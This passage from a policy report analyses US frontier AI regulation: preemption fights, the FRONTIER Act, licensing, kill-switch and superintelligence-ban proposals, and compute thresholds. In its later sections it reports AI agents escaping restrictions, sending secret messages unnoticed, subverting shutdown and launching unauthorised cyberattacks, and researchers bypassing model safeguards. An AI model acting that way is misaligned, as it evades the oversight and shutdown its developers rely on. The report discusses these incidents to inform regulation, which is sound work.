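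Early rules may also be wrong, because legislators are writing them for a technology that changes within months. One national rule is easier to correct than fifty state rules, and a mistake in it does less harm if the rule mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

These are good reasons to have a national rule. They are much weaker reasons to remove state laws before a national rule exists.

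### From the Action Plan to the March 2026 recommendations

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". CSIS highlights two of the plan's recommendations on state laws. Federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding, and to limit the money if those rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. But the plan also supported research on controlling AI and called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models.

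Trump went further in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify those laws by 11 March 2026 and refer them to the task force, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

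In March 2026 the White House published a short, seven-part set of recommendations for a federal AI law. In one part, it asks Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. CSIS interprets the aim as a light national framework that would displace existing and future state laws.

### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

The White House needed Congress because the US Constitution ranks federal statutes above state law, but an executive order only instructs federal officials. It cannot repeal SB 53 or excuse a developer from obeying it. Even if a state loses a federal grant over its law, companies there must still comply with that law.

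The task force can ask a court to block a state law. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first refer the law, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must then grant an injunction. Congress can override state laws directly, as it did in the Airline Deregulation Act, which expressly barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

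The Justice Department also needs a legal ground for each suit. According to Mondaq's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, the grounds in the department's memo include undue interference with interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law. Both are hard to use against the frontier laws. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork, although most of the affected producers were in other states. The second ground requires an existing federal law that the state law conflicts with, and there is hardly any federal law on frontier safety.

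The first federal challenge relied on a different ground. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block Colorado's SB24-205, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The law covers discrimination by AI in areas such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, and was the only state law the December order named.

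The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

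Even a complete victory in Colorado would do little to threaten the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Those laws have no rules on discrimination, so the equal protection argument doesn't apply to them.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a restricted release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Someone with such a model could break into systems faster than their owners could repair them. The federal government, which had treated regulation as the main danger, now also faced a security problem.

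CSIS reports that the White House then briefly considered, for the first time under this administration, government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible order under which models with major security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe", which would have come close to a licensing requirement.

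The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was much milder. Companies may give the government access to a model before release, but they don't have to. According to Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes another voluntary measure in the order, a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate their work on software vulnerabilities.

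The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to establish a classified process by 1 August for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The agencies would use the results to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model", according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. A capability test might catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which the states' compute threshold can miss. But outsiders cannot examine a classified test as they can the states' threshold.

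The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* concludes that the administration is governing AI mainly through security and procurement, without creating a regulatory regime. Much therefore depends on developers' cooperation. By June, the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, but no law requires companies to sign such agreements.

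On 12 June, ten days after the June order, the government used a compulsory power to bar people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mills reports that the Commerce Department imposed the ban by a letter telling Anthropic that it needed export licences, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. The United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The administration lifted the controls within weeks, ending what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff with effects around the world.

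The episode weakens the claim that the federal approach is light. For a company with customers abroad, a sudden export ban can cost far more than a duty to publish a safety framework, and it is harder to plan for. The ban is also poorly matched to the danger, since it does not stop an American from using the model to attack an American hospital. A developer could reasonably prefer a statute with known criteria to a voluntary arrangement under which an official can impose restrictions by letter.

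### From a ten-year ban to a three-year freeze

Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws without replacing them. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, and it would have placed no new federal safety duties on developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

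The next major attempt to override state law offered federal duties in return. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act with four colleagues from both parties. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use or deploy the models.

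In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, much as in California. They would also need independent audits twice a year and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports. The Commerce Secretary could also set minimum quality standards by regulation, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), whereas California's law has no such minimum.

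The same document states that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish federalizing from preemption. Similar national duties would replace the state laws, and state attorneys general could still enforce those duties. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, would simply lapse during the freeze.

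The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the present floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. If a new danger appeared in 2027, states could not respond by regulating how companies develop models, even if Congress did nothing.

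Critics also expected the freeze to cover more state laws than its sponsors intended, because the boundary between development and use is unclear. For example, a state might require chatbots to refuse to give children instructions for self-harm. That rule would govern how a product behaves in use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could argue in court that the state was regulating development.

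More than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats and 98 Republicans) asked Congress on 16 June to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

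### The two versions of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded quickly, introducing the frontier part of the draft on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan's office said in a release carried by Capitol Releases that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of comments. The bill would now displace state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting only where they concern catastrophic risk. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay that praises the sponsors' speed, the bill's summary still lists the three state frontier laws among those the bill would displace.

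The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and license the organisations that audit the largest developers. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days for each of three sets of regulations, including minimum requirements for safety frameworks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Reportable incidents would include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

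Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers. If the July bill had passed unchanged, Californian employees could have lost SB 53's protections without getting federal ones.

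*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill's administrative design. A single line in the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary, which the Commerce Secretary would fill without a Senate vote. This matters more when states have lost their own powers, because a Commerce Secretary who disliked the law could appoint someone unlikely to enforce it, and no state could respond with a stricter rule.

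On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to her office's release, which Targeted News Service carried. The revision makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed and lets federal officials order a developer to correct shortcomings. It also changes how the Under Secretary takes office.

The table applies each proposal to three kinds of state law.

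| State law | Ten-year moratorium (2025) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Trahan's revision (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier audits stricter than any federal ones | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Blocked | Allowed |
| Published summaries of training data | Blocked | Blocked for three years | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Limits on employers' use of hiring tools | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

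The November version addresses Carson's objection but gives up most of what supporters of a single national rule wanted. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" when he introduced the July bill, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. Under the November version, a developer would have to meet the federal minimum and then check for stricter state rules, which could differ from one state to the next.

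### The states' reply

Defenders of the state laws reply that frontier developers hardly face a patchwork. Only three states have frontier laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS found similar measures in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments. A developer can write one framework detailed enough for New York and use it in all three states.

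The concern for start-ups is also misplaced here, because the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is a better objection to laws like Colorado's, which cover many more firms. Yet the July bill would have left most such laws in place and overridden the three that already resemble one another.

The state laws also do not interfere with federal security work. A company can publish a framework in California and let the National Security Agency test the same model, and SB 53 allows the company to redact anything that would endanger national security.

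This reply is convincing about the present, but less so about the future. Illinois has already added an independent audit requirement that California rejected, and New York's new office can add reporting duties by regulation. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, and CSIS warns that small disagreements over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation. CSIS still regards the states as useful places to test rules, since their most burdensome proposals failed and the moderate ones became law. But a rule in California affects how a company develops a model that people use in every state, so a mistake there would affect people elsewhere too.

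### Before the new Congress

H.R. 9925 was still pending in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that in August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 16 September Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately.

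Rival plans have since appeared, and members who want a federal safety law disagree about which one to support. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. On the day Trahan released her revision, Beyer joined Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in publishing a different outline, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

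If H.R. 9925 has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would probably start from the party's own framework rather than Trahan's agreement with Obernolte. The White House has asked for broader preemption than either version of the FRONTIER Act offers, and the president can veto a narrower bill.

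New York's law and the first duties in Illinois take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins. Large developers will then be filing ownership statements and risk summaries with state offices. The longer Congress takes to pass a uniform federal rule, the more of this work they will already have done and the less the rule will save them.

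## Proposals for power to stop a model: licences, duties of care and bans

The United States has no law designed to stop a dangerous AI model. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which exist to keep goods and technology from leaving the country. Several bills and drafts would create a power specifically to stop dangerous models. They differ most in what the government would have to prove before using it.

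### The case for asking permission first

Supporters of blocking powers want governments to require approval for the most capable models, as they already do before a company sells a new medicine or starts up a nuclear reactor. They argue that a penalty after a catastrophe comes too late. Nobody can recall a spreading pathogen or copied model weights the way a carmaker recalls a faulty car.

They also argue that restraint should not depend on a developer's goodwill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says that Meta and OpenAI promised in 2025 to stop development if their models became too dangerous to operate safely, that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023, and that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Even a sincere promise is hard to keep, since a company that pauses alone loses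 customers to its competitors. A law can make them all pause at once, at least within one country.

The argument became more urgent in the summer of 2026. Sanders's office reports that in July more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and that OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

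The loss-of-control incidents mentioned in the letter support controls on development more than controls on release, because they involved unreleased models. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would not have covered them.

### What the government would have to prove

| Legal tool | What it does | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Forbids training or releasing a covered model without permission | The developer must show that it meets the criteria |
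| Duty of care with power to block | Requires developers to guard against catastrophe and lets the state stop an unsafe release | The state must show that the developer was careless or the model is unsafe |
| Emergency stop order | Suspends a model, even one already in use | The state must show a serious and immediate danger, but no wrongdoing |
| Ban on a class of systems | Forbids building or using them at all | The state must show that a system fits the definition |

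Of these proposals, licensing gives the state the strongest position when the evidence is unclear. If tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, a regulator can refuse to license it, whereas a regulator seeking an emergency order would probably fail.

### Licences

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) discussed licences for developing and deploying frontier models, alongside safety standards and a duty to report to regulators.

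A regulator deciding whether to license a training run has no model to test yet, so it has to judge the developer, including its security, its testing plans and its ability to stop the run. If the licence is for release instead, the regulator can examine the model itself, but the developer may already have been using it internally for months.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a requirement close to a release licence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. An advanced AI system could not enter interstate or foreign commerce until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The programme would include attacks by testers looking for weaknesses and third-party evaluations, and would collect evidence for a permanent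 system. The bill's text calls for a plan that recommends certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results.

MIRI is a research institute that favours an international halt to superintelligence. Its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, welcomes the bill as a first step but criticises it for not requiring companies to disclose a system before they start training it or use it internally.

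### A duty of care with a power to block

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would combine a duty on developers with a power to stop their models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that people close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction.

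The senators had not published the bill's text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Reuters obtained from Senate aides and others. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

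A duty of care governs the developer's conduct, while a blocking power applies to the model. A developer can take care and still produce a dangerous model if nobody yet knows an adequate safeguard, and a model built carelessly may be too weak to hurt anyone. The final text would therefore need to specify whether developers can contest a blocking decision by showing that they took care. If they can, the government could not stop a dangerous model made by a careful developer.

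Three US senators came close to a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic held it up, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close*. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions.

Yet in a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It then gave lawmakers its own draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Under the reported draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers and their models, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge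 to suspend the model.

The judge could act only on a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm that meets the severity threshold for catastrophic risk in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This is narrower than the June framework, which would have allowed action on a "significant" risk and also covered automated AI research. The draft would reportedly stop other federal agencies from suspending models under the same scheme. Anthropic was the target of the June export ban, so it has its own reasons to want a single agency and a judge involved.

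### Emergency stop orders

An emergency power applies only when something has gone badly wrong, so it doesn't affect most releases. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the idea lost support after the bill was vetoed. In a comparison that runs to June 2026, CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

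The idea returned within weeks. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their restrictions. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a model. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would also have to build the technical means to comply with these orders.

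The SAFE AI Act, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined in November, includes a similar power within a broader law. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties for violations. The government could also stop a model that poses a "serious and immediate danger", in the words of the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. States could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the bill's text. (The FRONTIER Act has an emergency authority too.)

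California may also reconsider. On 18 November the governor's office released recommendations that call for a power to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The governor-elect has said he will work on them with the legislature from January, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on Bureau of AI, a blog on managing AI risk. The post notes that neither the summary of California's recommendations nor that of the SAFE AI Act states what evidence would count as an emergency.

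Such an order also has to arrive in time and reach every copy of the model. OpenAI's two-week delay in July suggests that the developer may not know about an emergency while it is happening. If hospitals and banks rely on the model, shutting it down also causes harm, and an official would have to weigh that harm within hours.

### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose the strictest measure. Their bill, announced in September 2026, would permanently ban the development or deployment of artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, counts two kinds of system as superintelligence. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government.

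The bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The sponsors' examples of dangerous abilities are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of these abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

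The bill would stop advanced AI development until the agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. For systems short of superintelligence, this amounts to a pause followed by something like a licence. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Without these, the ban might only move development abroad.

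### Objections to blocking powers

**Capture.** The companies that know most about frontier models would help write the criteria for approving them, and could favour criteria that they already meet. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for a power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework would exempt most start-ups, as the state laws do. It has a similar revenue threshold, but also covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A fast-growing rival would still become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor. The stalled Senate talks also suggest that one large developer can already influence the details of enforcement.

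**There is no agreed test for danger.** Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. Developers might choose the least demanding evaluators, so it suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Supporters of licences can reply that poor tests are a reason for caution, and that a developer should not release a model it cannot show is safe. But no test can prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm. A regulator that demanded such proof would refuse every application, so to approve any model it would need an agreed standard for accepting weaker evidence.

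**Overbreadth.** Reason argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the Sanders–Casar bill would ban. The sponsors' announcement does describe models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaping control and hacking other companies' systems. The sponsors could answer that a developer might be able to repair a model, since their agency would supervise the removal of such traits. That would not address the broader definition, which a capable chatbot might already meet. Vagueness is a particular problem in a law that carries prison terms, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not make clear what it forbids.

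Marcus (2026) objects to the ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, although he told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

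A stop order cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the state has to decide before the model is published. The test is also harder for an open model to pass. Filters may make a hosted model acceptable, but users can remove an open model's safeguards, so a regulator would have to judge it as though it had none. Supporters of open models can fairly object that this would keep the most capable ones from academics and small companies, who study them and build on them. A regulator would answer that the stricter treatment reflects a real difference in risk. An American licence requirement would not, however, stop people from downloading a Chinese model.

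If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, governments may do better to build resilience against them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will be transformative but expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call for institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. On this view, a blocking order stops one product, while better-protected hospital networks would help against every attacker, including one with a foreign or stolen model.

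The case for resilience is a good argument for spending on defence, but it does not rule out a power to block models. Anthropic's framework recommends both, and notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. Holding back a model for six months could give software companies time to fix the weaknesses it can find. Resilience is less useful against a model that escapes control, because nobody knows what defences that would require.

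### Evidence that could survive a court challenge

Suppose the laboratory behind the airline's chatbot wants to release a successor that may help untrained people grow a dangerous virus. The government blocks the release, and the laboratory goes to court.

The evidence needed to stop a model depends partly on whether an agency or a court issues the order. An American court reviewing an agency's order normally asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and reasonably explained its decision. The agency need not prove that a disaster would have happened. If the agency has to sue for an injunction, as under Anthropic's draft, it must persuade the judge that the order is justified. Disputed test results might therefore be enough to uphold an agency's order but not to obtain an injunction.

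Anthropic's June framework would make the judge's task easier by limiting the grounds for action. The agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. A court could check most of this from documents. The agency could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards, but it could not substitute its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if classified intelligence revealed a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

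To defend a decision based on the danger itself, the government would need measurements of at least four things:

- **What the model adds.** A trial could compare how many untrained volunteers complete a harmless but similar laboratory task with the model and with an ordinary search engine.
- **How well the safeguards hold.** Testers could record how many hours of skilled work it takes to get round them.
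- **How other models perform.** Without results from the same tests on comparable models, the laboratory could argue that the government had singled it out.
- **What the order would achieve.** If an equally capable model is already free to download, blocking this one may prevent little.

Imminence is much harder to measure than what a model is able to do, because it also depends on what someone is about to do with the model. If the Commerce Department could not identify anyone planning to grow the virus, a judge applying the wording of Anthropic's draft might refuse to suspend a model that plainly helps people grow it. The phrase "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act outline could cause the same difficulty. Congress could avoid it by basing the decision on test results alone. For example, it could prohibit release when a model raises volunteers' success rate by a set amount and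 testers defeat its safeguards within a set number of hours. The judge would then only have to decide whether the government had measured correctly.

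## Which models and developers should be covered

A power to stop dangerous models only works on models that the law covers. Companies also need to know whether they have duties, preferably before they start building. The EU, the US states and South Korea all use training compute as the first test of coverage, and the US states add a revenue threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers want to cover the models with the most dangerous abilities, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer can estimate compute in advance, because it has to plan a large training run and reserve the chips. Compute also tracks ability roughly. Models tend to improve when they have more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside them) and when they train on more text, and compute rises with both. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose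 AI models* (2025), concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now. The guidelines give a simple estimate for large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. This estimate applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the estimate should count only those.

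A developer can also calculate the number of operations from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed, come to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

CSIS traces the US figure of 10^26 to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and notes that it also became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators.

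### Where each law draws its line

| Category | Training compute | Other conditions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 | Generates language, or makes images or video from text | The model's actual range of abilities decides |
| EU: model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | None | Provider can seek exemption; Commission can designate models below the line |
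| US states: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None on revenue | New York exempts university research |
| US states: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | As above |
| South Korea: high-performance AI | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology; broad and serious risk | None |

The EU's lower compute threshold is only a rule of thumb. It is roughly the compute developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. An unusually versatile model below the threshold can still count as a general-purpose model, and a model that only transcribes speech does not count even if its training took 10^24 operations.

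Above the upper threshold of 10^25, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The provider can try to rebut this with benchmark results, forecasts and details of how it built the model. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission thinks a well-protected model still poses risks that someone must manage. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal. Since the comparison is with the most advanced models of the day, a model with a given level of ability should become easier to exempt over time.

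The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and its number of business users in the EU. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a large group cannot stay under the revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. The $500 million threshold only determines which frontier developers have the fuller duties, although CSIS describes it as a condition for any coverage. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same two figures. So did New York, although its act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state,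 according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

South Korea's Enforcement Decree adds two conditions to the compute threshold. A system must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer therefore cannot tell from training compute alone whether the rules apply to it.

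### What counts towards the total

A developer usually trains a model on a large body of text and then improves it in further stages. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. California's statute counts the compute used in both, along with the compute used in the original training run. The EU does too, since its general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment.

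Unlike California's statute, the EU's guidelines address synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward the new model's total. A dense model with a trillion parameters that wrote a trillion tokens of private training text would add about 2 × 10^24 operations to that total, because generating text takes two operations per parameter for each token.

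When developers in the EU count training compute, they can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. But if the developer starts from the larger model's weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts.

The EU and California treat companies that modify other developers' models differently. In the EU, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original compute becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. If it cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. In California, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough compute of its own to pass the law's compute threshold. The law therefore does not cover a start-up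 that lightly fine-tunes someone else's open frontier model.

### Three invented models

Three laboratories each offer a dense language model to customers in the EU, South Korea and the three US states.

- **Model A** has 400 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 operations.
- **Model B** has 1 trillion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.2 × 10^26. Its developer had $300 million in revenue last year.
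- **Model C** is a distilled model with a total of 3 × 10^24, but its skills match those of the best models on the market.

| | EU | US states | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Systemic risk, unless exempted | Not covered | Not covered |
| Model B | Systemic risk, unless exempted | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Covered if it meets the extra conditions |
| Model C | General-purpose; systemic risk if designated | Not covered | Not covered |

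Because the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, Model A's developer must assess and reduce severe risks in Europe but has no duties under the American frontier laws. The gap also matters for real companies. Schwab and colleagues note that France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere are both below 10^26 on estimated compute.

Under the US state laws, Model B's developer has to publish basic facts about the model, but not a safety framework. If its revenue passes $500 million during 2027, it becomes a large developer in January 2028. Until then, it could be selling one of the most capable models in the world with only the lighter duties. Model B's compute figure could also be disputed. The EU accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and with an error of that size, Model B's true total could be as low as 8.4 × 10^25, below the US line. The state laws don't specify an estimation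 method or a margin of error.

Model C is the most troubling case. The EU's Act puts any model with high-impact capabilities in the upper tier, whatever its compute, so in principle Model C belongs there from the start. But under the present rules its provider would not have to notify the Commission, because the model has not met a compute threshold. It would probably stay in the lower tier until the Commission noticed and designated it. The US states could not cover it without changing their laws.

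### The evidence against fixed lines

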